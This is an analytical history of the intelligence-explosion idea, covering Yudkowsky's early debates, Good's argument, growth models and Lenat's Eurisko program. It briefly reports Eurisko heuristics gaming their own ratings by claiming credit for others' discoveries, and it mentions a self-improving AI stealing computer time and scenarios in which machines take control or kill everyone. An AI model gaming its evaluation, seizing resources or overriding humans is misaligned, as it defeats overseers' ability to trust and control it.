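The complexity barrier is Yudkowsky's reply to Damien Sullivan, who told him in December 1996 that a human might be a kind of universal Turing machine, a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If so, a person with a pencil and enough paper could work through a superintelligence's thoughts one step at a time, and nothing would be beyond human understanding in principle. Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong". He imagined a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10^18 states could produce. The brain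 has about 10^14 synapses, so it can't hold a description of the whole process, however long the person spends on the individual steps. He added that a trained dog could move a Turing machine's tokens around without understanding the computation, and that if he simulated all of another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts.

He was right that carrying out a computation doesn't amount to understanding it. But this doesn't show that superintelligences will run such enormous processes, a claim he himself called "questionable". He fell back on short programs so dense that a human could read the code and still not see what it does. Sullivan answered this too, in a post to the September discussion, where he said he had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies already build things too complex for one person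 to understand, and people can still predict that the aeroplane will fly.

The simplicity barrier is more original, and Yudkowsky was apparently the first to describe it in this form. He noticed that people who imagine the future usually start from the present and change a few details. Programmers do the same with old code, because rewriting everything takes too much time and patience. A superintelligence would have plenty of both, so it could start from scratch. Yudkowsky wrote that most of human life depends on evolution, the physics of large objects and game theory, and he expected all three to disappear. A basketball in flight, he wrote, uses septillions of particles to compute a simple integral, and a superintelligence would find a more efficient way. Emotions and social customs, which rest on the same foundations, would disappear too.

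He concludes from this that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity must be able to explain the argument to an AI that starts with no human assumptions. This test rules out a lot of careless forecasting, including his own earlier confidence in ethical Powers, since he now admits that he hadn't had "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant. Bostrom's sphere of colonisation might still pass, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.

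Yudkowsky concluded that the Singularity is beyond our comprehension, but he attached several conditions, and one of them concedes most of what Finney wanted. The claim applied to the "internal processes if not necessarily the external goals". He might even bet, he wrote, that the behaviour humans could observe would follow a few simple rules, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers. He listed three:

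- Do superintelligences still need to be efficient, and so have a use for our atoms?
- Do they consider humans valuable?
- If so, would they upgrade people by force?

If superintelligences need atoms and don't value humans, everyone dies. If they value humans and would use force, people become superintelligences too. If they value humans but wouldn't use force, people live in simulated worlds until they choose to grow up. If they neither need atoms nor value humans, they probably give people all the capacity they want, on the theory that this encourages Singularities, or leave them alone. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question and wrote that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. But he had narrowed a general inability to predict to three specific unknowns, which were whether superintelligences need atoms, whether they value humans, and whether they would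 use force. The last two concern the superintelligences' goals, which their designers might be able to influence.

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that designers shouldn't try to program lasting goals into a superintelligence. *Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen "Zone Barriers", reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world more or less alone, and rates the plausibility of each. He named them after the Zones of Thought in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where superhuman thinking is possible only at the edge of the galaxy. Superintelligences might leave our universe for a better one, or conclude that life is meaningless and stop; he rated both moderately probable. The last barrier was that they might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that humans had programmed into them. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that it was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". He gave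 an 85 per cent chance that rational goals were certain to displace arbitrary ones beyond some level of intelligence, at least in an AI that humans could design. Bostrom, writing for the same discussion, had called it a mistake to think that intelligence by itself would make a being abandon its goals.

### From horizon to school of thought

CFAI attempts to design the goals that Yudkowsky had expected in 1998 a superintelligence would discard. In its abstract, he promises the design features and cognitive architecture needed for a benevolent AI, and an analysis of how design decisions affect the differences between AI and human psychology. This project makes sense only if the programmers' choices still matter after the AI has become far more intelligent than they are. In the closing pages he still writes of a "core of unknowability", but calling it a core implies that a good deal about a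 superintelligence can be known. The designer only has to influence what the AI is trying to do when it makes decisions, and does not have to predict the decisions themselves. Yudkowsky even left it to the AI to decide whether to become a Sysop.

Yudkowsky later put this more neatly. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* says that nobody can predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, because anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue. The companion article on Vinge's Law adds that people may still be able to predict that a more intelligent agent will achieve its goals. For example, a spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its next move. This version keeps Vinge's argument about writing superhuman characters but drops his conclusion that nothing after the singularity can be predicted. It does require knowing the agent's goals, which Deep Blue's programmers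 had set in advance.

Yudkowsky was slower to change his definition of "Singularity". On 30 July 2001, six weeks after CFAI 1.0, he reposted his letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal, which defines "Singularity" as the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of predictions. This definition still implied that prediction would fail, although his main project depended on predicting at least that a well-designed goal would survive.

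In an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) posted on 30 September, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts |
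| Event Horizon | Greater minds will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The cycle runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims supported one another, but that the strong claims tended to conflict. Anyone who extends today's rate of progress in computer chips to 2099 is predicting how a world run by smarter-than-human minds will behave, which is impossible if the strong Event Horizon claim is true. They are also assuming that such minds would do research no faster than humans, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other, since a rapid climb to superintelligence is a prediction about what happens after the first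 smarter-than-human mind appears. Yudkowsky called the Event Horizon the original meaning of "Singularity" and listed Vinge as its only advocate. He listed himself and I. J. Good under the Intelligence Explosion.

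## Self-improving machines from Turing and Good to Vinge

Others came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion before Good, but each left out something that later versions needed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects the main passages in a timeline for the forum LessWrong.

In 1948 John von Neumann, writing about construction rather than intelligence, wrote that a simple automaton can only build automata less complicated than itself, but that one above a certain level of complexity could copy itself or build "higher entities". Lecturing at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he added that above this level the process could "become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He didn't say how long a generation would take, or whether a more complex automaton would be more intelligent.

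Alan Turing, unlike von Neumann, started from machine thinking. In 1951 he described ways in which intelligent computers might learn and improve, and expected that once machine thinking had begun, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought the machines would take control at some stage. Von Neumann's account included neither the speed nor the outcome. But Turing did not describe machines building better machines. His machines improve by learning, which could let them surpass humans without ever designing more intelligent successors.

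In 1959, Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, argued that once a machine was good enough at design, people could set it to work on "an even better machine", and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that people would hand over every problem of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. He also said that the machines should aim to serve human beings.

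Good published his better-known statement, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", in 1965. According to his note in the paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished a first draft in April 1963. In this version, the explosion starts with a machine far better than people at everything, whereas in the 1959 version the machine only had to be good enough at designing machines.

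### Good's argument

The 1965 argument is only a few sentences long. Set out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. People will build one. (Good thought it more probable than not that they would do so in the twentieth century.)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
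5. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
6. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's date was wrong, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Step 4 is less certain than it looks. It relies on the machine being a better designer than the people who designed it, but Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, and the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be the work of thousands of people building on one another's results for decades. A machine that outdid any one of them might still take a long time to improve on what they had done together.

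Step 5, which Good leaves mostly unstated, is the weakest. Each machine might design a better successor, but the gains might still shrink. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty. The gains could also stay the same size but take longer and longer to find, and Good says nothing about time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. With that premise, the machines keep improving, though perhaps slowly.

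Computer chess provides some evidence against the premise. In a blog post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy compared Good's claim with the record of chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially over that period, but playing strength, measured by the standard Elo rating, grew linearly. If the ability to design AI behaves the same way, enormous improvements in computing power and algorithms would produce only steady progress.

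However, the Elo scale makes these gains look smaller than they are. A player 100 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score 64 per cent, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains points at a steady rate therefore multiplies its odds against any opponent whose rating stays the same. Nobody has an equivalent scale for skill at designing minds, so it is hard to say whether "linear" progress there would be slow. The chess programs also relied on people to improve them.

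The Extropians had a version of this argument in September 1998. A member wrote that search problems grow exponentially, so ten times the computing power brings only a modest improvement in problem-solving. Yudkowsky recognised this as number 12 on his list of Zone Barriers, "Basic upper limit", and replied that quantum computers should, at least in theory, be able to handle exponential searches. This was too hopeful. In a search with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the number of possibilities in steps, or about a thousand steps for a million possibilities. That is a large reduction, but the number of steps still grows exponentially as the problem gets bigger.

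### The arithmetic of *Staring into the Singularity*

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay makes a different argument, about speed. He first says that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years "of work", and finally every two *subjective* years of work, and the whole argument depends on that rewording. He used the same reasoning in a letter of November 1996, with a doubling time of eighteen months instead of two years. The passage from the essay circulated widely, and Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied it to a blog about online communities.

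Counted from the point at which AIs match human researchers, the times between doublings add up to

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, the AIs run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years remain before the four-year limit. After ten doublings they are about a thousand times faster, with a day and a half left, and after twenty they are a million times faster, with two minutes left. If the AIs moved to faster hardware continuously, instead of waiting for each full doubling, they would reach the limit sooner, after about 2.9 years.

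The sum is correct, but it needs several assumptions:

- AIs do all the research, and think faster in exact proportion to their hardware.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought, however many have gone before.
- Only thinking takes time.
- Physics allows unlimited speed.

The last assumption is false, as Yudkowsky surely knew, but dropping it barely weakens the argument, because a process that stopped after twenty doublings would still transform the world. The assumption about thinking time matters more. Somebody has to build the new computers, and if a chip factory needs three months to produce each generation, speed can double at most four times a year. Growth would still be very fast, but it would be exponential and never reach infinity.

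Harder problems would also change the result. Suppose that each doubling takes more work than the last, always by the same factor.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Calendar years per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, ... | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125, ... | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, ... | Steady exponential growth |
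| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, ... | Doublings come ever more slowly |

The argument can therefore hold even if research gets harder, as long as the work needed for each doubling grows by a factor of less than two. The historical record doesn't show whether growth would stay below that limit. Chip designers kept up their pace while hiring more people and using faster computers as tools, so a two-year doubling time doesn't mean that each doubling took the same amount of work.

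Papworth compared the passage to a joke about Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had supposedly grown so fast that by 2019 they would be a third of the world's population. Nothing about impersonating Elvis creates more impersonators at that rate, whereas Yudkowsky gave a reason for his trend to accelerate. His argument is therefore better than the one in the joke, but his date was just as much an extrapolation. It was 2021 in the passage that Papworth copied and about 2025 in the letter. The version with the slower doubling has the earlier date when it should have the later one, so the two versions must also use different figures for the brain or for existing computers.

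That letter helps to date the argument. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that his web page "expands the arguments given above", which included the eighteen-month series, so some form of the series was evidently in the essay from the start. The two-year figures, though, may be no older than the 2001 copy of the essay, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument eleven years earlier, in "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985). He modelled a research community of people and machines. The larger the community, the faster it increases the problem-solving ability that a dollar buys. A fixed yearly budget therefore buys more machine researchers each year, and they speed up the next round of improvement. In his equations, this growth becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity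 point".

Both models reach infinity because the product of the research also does the research. In Yudkowsky's model the same researchers get faster, while in Solomonoff's the same money buys more researchers. Solomonoff's model includes a budget, so readers can consider the effect of cutting it. Solomonoff also has to assume that a thousand researchers make progress a thousand times as fast as one, which is doubtful when they need one another's results. Yudkowsky doesn't need this assumption, because a team running at double speed finishes its thinking in half the time.

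Neither model quite matches Good's explosion, in which the machines get better at thinking. Yudkowsky's series requires chip designers to get faster but not smarter, so a mind sped up like Vinge's dog would satisfy it if it could design chips. Yudkowsky was aware of the difference in 1996. That December, Damien Sullivan warned him that he couldn't assume intelligence would keep rising, because the curve "could plateau at some universal point". Yudkowsky replied with a definition from *Staring into the Singularity*, in which smartness is the measure of what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend. This definition separates smartness from speed, but it doesn't show that intelligence won't plateau.

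### When the reaction sustains itself

By 1998 Yudkowsky had a better answer, prompted by More's doubt that human-level AI would lead immediately to superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and in *Singularity Analysis* he tried to work out when the objection would hold.

He used three quantities: power, which is the hardware available to the AI; efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware; and intelligence, which depends on both. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. In the short run the hardware is fixed, so the AI can become more intelligent only by raising its efficiency.

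Suppose an AI gains one unit of intelligence, and the better code it can now write adds *k* more units. Those units add *k*² more, and so on. If *k* stays at one half, the total approaches two units and the AI stalls, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If *k* is one or more, the gains don't shrink. (The letter *k* comes from his 2013 paper. In 1998 he wrote about the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence.) He called the level at which the process begins to sustain itself the Transcend Point. Further up is the Singularity Point, where the AI is smart enough to improve its hardware too. Beyond that, he wrote, the process continues forever, reaches infinity in a finite time or dies out unimaginably far above the human level, "depending on who you ask". Infinity, now one of three possibilities, had been the conclusion of his 1996 letter.

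This goes further than Good did by identifying what would have to be true for the explosion to fail. Yudkowsky even strengthened More's case by pointing out that all human beings have roughly the same intelligence, and that this might be the level at which every mind gets stuck. His own Algernon's Law, that simple enhancements to the human mind are evolutionary disadvantages, seemed to support that possibility.

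He replied that people don't wire their own brains. A genetically controlled process does, and it doesn't get smarter when the person does. We can therefore infer little from the human level about where a mind that rewrites itself would stop. This is a good reply to the claim that AIs will stall at our level, but it isn't a reason to think that *k* would be one or more at any other level. For that he relied on his picture of a seed AI. He expected it to stall below human intelligence, because it wouldn't yet understand its own architecture, and then to shoot past the human level once it did. He thought that with exactly the wrong amount of hardware it might stay near the human level for years, but for no more than ten. No calculation supports this figure, and he repeatedly conceded that More could be right.

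*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* returned to the same question fifteen years later and illustrated it with a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them the multiplication factor was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the example shows that the speed of the returns matters as much as their size.

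He then describes three possible outcomes for machines that use their intelligence to become more intelligent. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one because results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. A machine that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908 units. If it reinvests those, its return rises to 6.915 and then hardly changes. Vinge had suggested much the same possibility in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), where the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. To make software twice as effective, engineers would then have to square the hardware's effectiveness, for example from a thousand to a million.

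In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work and growth speeds up, but no single AI matters much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. Even this outcome would be far from ordinary, since Hanson predicted that the world economy would reach a doubling time of between a month and a year.

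Yudkowsky favours the third outcome, the explosion, in which *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly. His main evidence is evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to find. He adds that people benefited from agriculture, science and computers but couldn't use the gains to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. It might begin by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, so it wouldn't have to wait for a chip factory. This answers the factory objection to the 1996 series, at least for the early stages. The argument from evolution is less convincing, because natural selection and engineers search in very different ways, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified".

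### How the idea reached Yudkowsky

Vinge is the most likely link between Good and Yudkowsky. He wrote in 1993 that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, there seemed to be no reason why that progress wouldn't include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". *Technological Singularity* then quotes Good's definition and his passage about the explosion. Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also described a way the runaway might fail, in which nobody could automate hardware design, computers leveled off in the early 2000s, and the world enjoyed a golden age with no further progress.

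Vinge's essay quotes Good's argument directly, and Yudkowsky had every reason to read the essay. But his letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal suggests that he either hadn't or didn't remember it well. He wrote that Vinge was the first person to use "Singularity" about the future, although the essay mentions von Neumann's earlier use just before it quotes Good. The letter doesn't prove that Yudkowsky hadn't read the essay, because he may have discounted von Neumann's use, as Vinge did.

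The letter doesn't mention Good. It cites the opening pages of Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* for the principle that enhanced minds are better at enhancing minds. Yudkowsky doesn't quite say he learned the principle there, but no other source for it has such direct support. Earlier novels also had self-improving computers. lukeprog lists Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), in which a computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet, and Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a computer worm that finds ways to raise its own intelligence. Yudkowsky could have come across either, but nothing shows that he did.

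CFAI treats the idea as a starting assumption. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AIs might far surpass the human level very quickly, including "recursive self-enhancement", extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. He cites nobody for this, and the reference list names neither Good nor Turing. The earliest dated credit to Good found so far is in Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk, drafted around 2006 and published in 2008, which cites Good's 1965 paper for recursive self-improvement. The mailing lists may contain an earlier mention.

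By 2013 Yudkowsky was calling the idea of an intelligence explosion "I. J. Good's thesis", and he opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph from 1965. Good did come first, but this credit doesn't show that Yudkowsky got the idea from him, since Yudkowsky had already asked the paper's central question in 1998 without crediting Good. He very probably inherited the basic idea from Vinge and adapted it by working out what would make the process stall. Solomonoff had published something close to Yudkowsky's doubling series in 1985, but no document connects the two men, and the arithmetic is simple enough that a seventeen-year-old who knew how fast computers were improving could have worked it out alone.

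## Seed AI and the program Eurisko

Yudkowsky could cite a working program, Eurisko, as well as Good's and Vinge's arguments about machines that nobody had built. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived Eurisko in 1976 and developed it over the following years. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it "the best existing example of a seed AI", and also the best existing example of any AI. Eurisko searched a subject for new ideas and could also search for better ways of searching.

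### Rules that work on rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's doctoral project, which explored elementary mathematics. Johnson (1984) explains in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to find less of value and defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat decided that his heuristics, written for sets, didn't suit the arithmetic AM had reached, and that his next program should be able to work on its own heuristics.

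Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes how he did this. Everything the program deals with is a "unit", a record with labelled slots. The unit for a weapon, for example, has slots for its type, its range and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is a unit too, with slots for the conditions under which it applies and the actions to take. Eurisko then works in a loop:

1. It picks a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic has its own list of tasks.
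2. It takes the task with the best reasons behind it, for example to find some prime numbers that read the same backwards.
3. It collects the heuristics attached to the concept in question, or to more general concepts, and runs the ones whose conditions hold.
4. It records how long the work took and what came of it, changes the ratings of the units involved and adds new tasks to the list.

Eurisko runs the same loop whether the task is about a prime number or a heuristic. In one case, a heuristic that Lenat calls H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record. Eurisko made a copy of H12 with "or" in place of "and" between its conditions. The copy passed its first test of relevance much more often, but it proved relevant in no more cases than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake.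 One of them, which it kept permanently, was a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

Lenat had expected such results much sooner. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that adding heuristics to the subjects AM explored had seemed straightforward. The difficulty was the length of the code. AM's mathematical definitions were a few lines of Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to one usually gave another meaningful definition. A heuristic had one "if" slot and one "then" slot, many of them over a page long, and a small change to that much code nearly always gave nonsense. Lenat divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and small changes started to make sense.

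### Warships and microchips

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science fiction war game. Players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and then fight another player's fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. The alterations were random at first, but the results then showed that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

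After weeks of simulated battles, Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the American championship of July 1981, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles. Most of his opponents had about twenty big ships. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. Eurisko also had a tiny ship that nothing could hit. The idea for it came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was one side's only survivor. Lenat won the tournament without having played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 he won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, they then told him they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time, so he stopped entering.

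Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for this. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He also admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules that had little bearing on real naval design. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough.

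The work on microchips came closer to engineering. Eurisko combined tiny regions of metal and silicon, worked out what the device would do, and checked whether that was useful. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. A heuristic that favoured symmetry led to a simple device that computed two logical functions at once, and James Gibbons of Stanford made working examples in April 1982. Other results were less practical, such as a memory cell that, according to Johnson, would have worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip.

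Eurisko did much worse on its own code, which matters most for a seed AI. Lenat had described about half of the program's functions to it as units. It noticed that a fast Lisp test for whether two things are the same could sometimes replace a slower one, and it made the substitution throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most of the substitutions caused bugs. Lenat had also stored the main loop as data so that Eurisko could rewrite it, and every attempt to do so ended in bugs. He compared a large program to thousands of parts in an unstable balance, which a random change is much more likely to upset than improve. (He had to protect some code from the program in any case, after one heuristic raised its own rating by claiming credit for other discoveries.)

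### Why Eurisko stalled, and the lesson Lenat drew

In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts. Two hundred were interesting, including eleven useful heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that great mathematicians might have left little to find there, or that he had organised the program's knowledge too rigidly. Eurisko also had a limited number of rules for finding heuristics, and when it had used them up it stopped making discoveries, as AM had. By 1987 the first excitement was over, and Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had seemed to promise a generation of automated super-mathematicians, which never appeared.

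Lenat concluded that such programs knew too little about the world. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that when people are stuck, they fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects. A doctor may think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. A program with a few hundred facts has little to make analogies from, and the more it knows, the more easily it can learn. By 1995, the project had taken about a hundred person-years and produced about a million hand-written statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat (Lenat 1995, *CYC*). Lenat hoped that this would be enough for Cyc to begin learning from ordinary text.

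In September 1998 Hanson reminded Yudkowsky that Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, believed most of the big discoveries in AI had been made and that progress now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He argued that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones, since Cyc had missed all its major goals. He conceded that common sense might be important, but said that a network of linked facts could not contain it.

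He was right about Cyc. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, reports that it consumed 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars and accumulated 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. But Cyc's failure doesn't show that Lenat had misunderstood why Eurisko stalled. The language models of the 2020s absorb vast amounts of knowledge from text, which suggests that Lenat was right about how much a machine needs to know but wrong that people had to type it in first.

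### What seed AI added to Good

According to Yudkowsky, Eurisko's insight was that heuristics that apply to any subject can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity* he also pointed out that the program had done things no human had done, in fields as different as games and chip design. In June 1999 he called it "scalable", meaning that more computing power would make its results qualitatively better, not just faster. He defined a seed AI, though, as one that understands its source code and can rewrite it. Eurisko could do this only in small pieces and usually badly, but it was his best example because there were so few others.

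Yudkowsky may have known about Eurisko since childhood. Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, reportedly one of the books Yudkowsky credited with making him a transhumanist, describes the program and its tournament victories. By September 1998, he knew it well enough to argue about it with Hanson.

The ultraintelligent machine Good described in 1965 surpasses every human before the intelligence explosion starts. Yudkowsky's seed AI starts out less able than a human, as Eurisko was, so a programmer could begin work on one right away instead of waiting for a machine like Good's. But Yudkowsky had to explain how the AI could improve itself while it was still worse than its programmers at most things.

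Yudkowsky's explanation was that programming would come naturally to the AI. He called source code the "ancestral savannah" of machine intelligence. People have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter painting a picture one dot at a time. An AI could have a "codic cortex", a module specialised for code. When Emlyn O'Regan, a list member, asked in June 1999 whether the AI would live in a simple simulated world or a realistic one, Yudkowsky replied that it needed neither, because it was already at home in code, the richest environment humans had found.

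If Yudkowsky was right, an AI could program brilliantly while still hopeless at everything else, and could then use that skill to improve the rest. Lenat's experience with Eurisko counts against this. Running on code gave the program no understanding of code, and it broke most of what it modified. Yudkowsky's codic cortex was supposed to supply that understanding, but in 1999 it existed only as a design.

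O'Regan came back in July with a better objection. To optimise itself, an AI needs a standard of what is better, and he thought that standard had to come from outside the code. Improving your code to get better at improving your code sounded circular and empty to him. Yudkowsky answered that it only sounds empty when put so generally. Eurisko's heuristics had improved other heuristics, but they were also being used on many other problems, which showed whether they worked. He gave the example of applying "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases", which produces "investigate cases close to extremes", a specific and useful rule.

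Eurisko did have a rule like this, which favoured nearly extreme solutions in fleet design, such as taking 96 ships when the limit was 100. According to Lenat, however, the program generalised the rule from simulated battles. That helps O'Regan's case, because the battles supplied an outside standard. Yudkowsky went on to say that an AI would need no problems besides self-improvement, since the parts of that task were varied enough to test one another, but Eurisko's record doesn't support this.

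### The equation

The remaining difference from Good concerns what does the improving. In Good's argument, one machine designs another. In September 1998, Yudkowsky contrasted a mind that something else improves with a mind that improves itself. Evolution improved human beings, and humans did not improve evolution in return. A seed AI would be "C" optimised by "C". He wrote this as

y′ = P(y).

Here y is the AI's ability, y′ is the rate at which that ability grows, and P gives the rate of progress possible at each level of ability. For human intelligence he would have written y′ = P(evolution), because the rate depends on evolution, which doesn't speed up as intelligence grows.

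The equation says that ability feeds back into progress, but it doesn't say how strongly. Suppose that ability starts at 1 and that P takes one of these forms:

| Progress per year | Ability reaches 2 | Ability reaches 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no feedback) | After 10 years | After 30 years | A straight line |
| 0.1 × y | After 7 years | After 14 years | Exponential growth |
| 0.1 × y² | After 5 years | After 7.5 years | Infinite after 10 years |
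| 0.1 ÷ y | After 15 years | After 75 years | Slower and slower growth |
| 0.1 × (3 − y) | After 7 years | Never | Levels off just below 3 |

Every row except the first describes a system that improves itself, and only one of these systems reaches infinity. Eurisko behaved like the system in the last row, making quick gains at first and then almost none.

Yudkowsky warned Hanson not to take the equation as a forecast. He would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it, and he was using it only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies. His own forecast came from "modeling the seed AI", which seems to have meant thinking through how his design would behave. He expected the hardest problem to be getting the AI to form symbols, followed by designing its architecture. After that, the AI would reach the human level and then, he guessed, far surpass it in a sudden burst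 of optimisation. He took the forecast no further because he thought every forecast that disagreed with his used flawed assumptions, and it would be odd if only his did not. The warning is honest, but the sudden burst has very little support, since nobody else could inspect the model in his head.

### The argument with Hanson

Hanson first objected that progress in AI does not come from half a dozen big insights. If it did, he argued, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Since no one can learn AI that way, most of the skill must consist of many small insights that take years to pick up. An AI improving itself would have to gather them too, which would make a sudden leap unlikely.

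Yudkowsky replied by summarizing general relativity in two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. Understanding those sentences takes years, but he insisted that they express one big insight. He then did the same for five pieces of AI research, including neural networks and Eurisko. These examples show that a big insight can be short and still hard to absorb. They do little to answer Hanson's point, because the years it takes to understand relativity go largely into learning the smaller things it depends on, and Yudkowsky agreed that these were important too.

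Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about history. Yudkowsky saw long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the appearance of modern humans. Hanson agreed that breakthroughs had happened but said they had changed growth rates without causing sudden jumps in totals. The number of early modern humans, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He expected growth to speed up again, but he thought this was a long way from "AI gods in a few weeks". This was his strongest argument, because he could accept that AI might matter as much as farming or industry did and still deny that the change would happen overnight.

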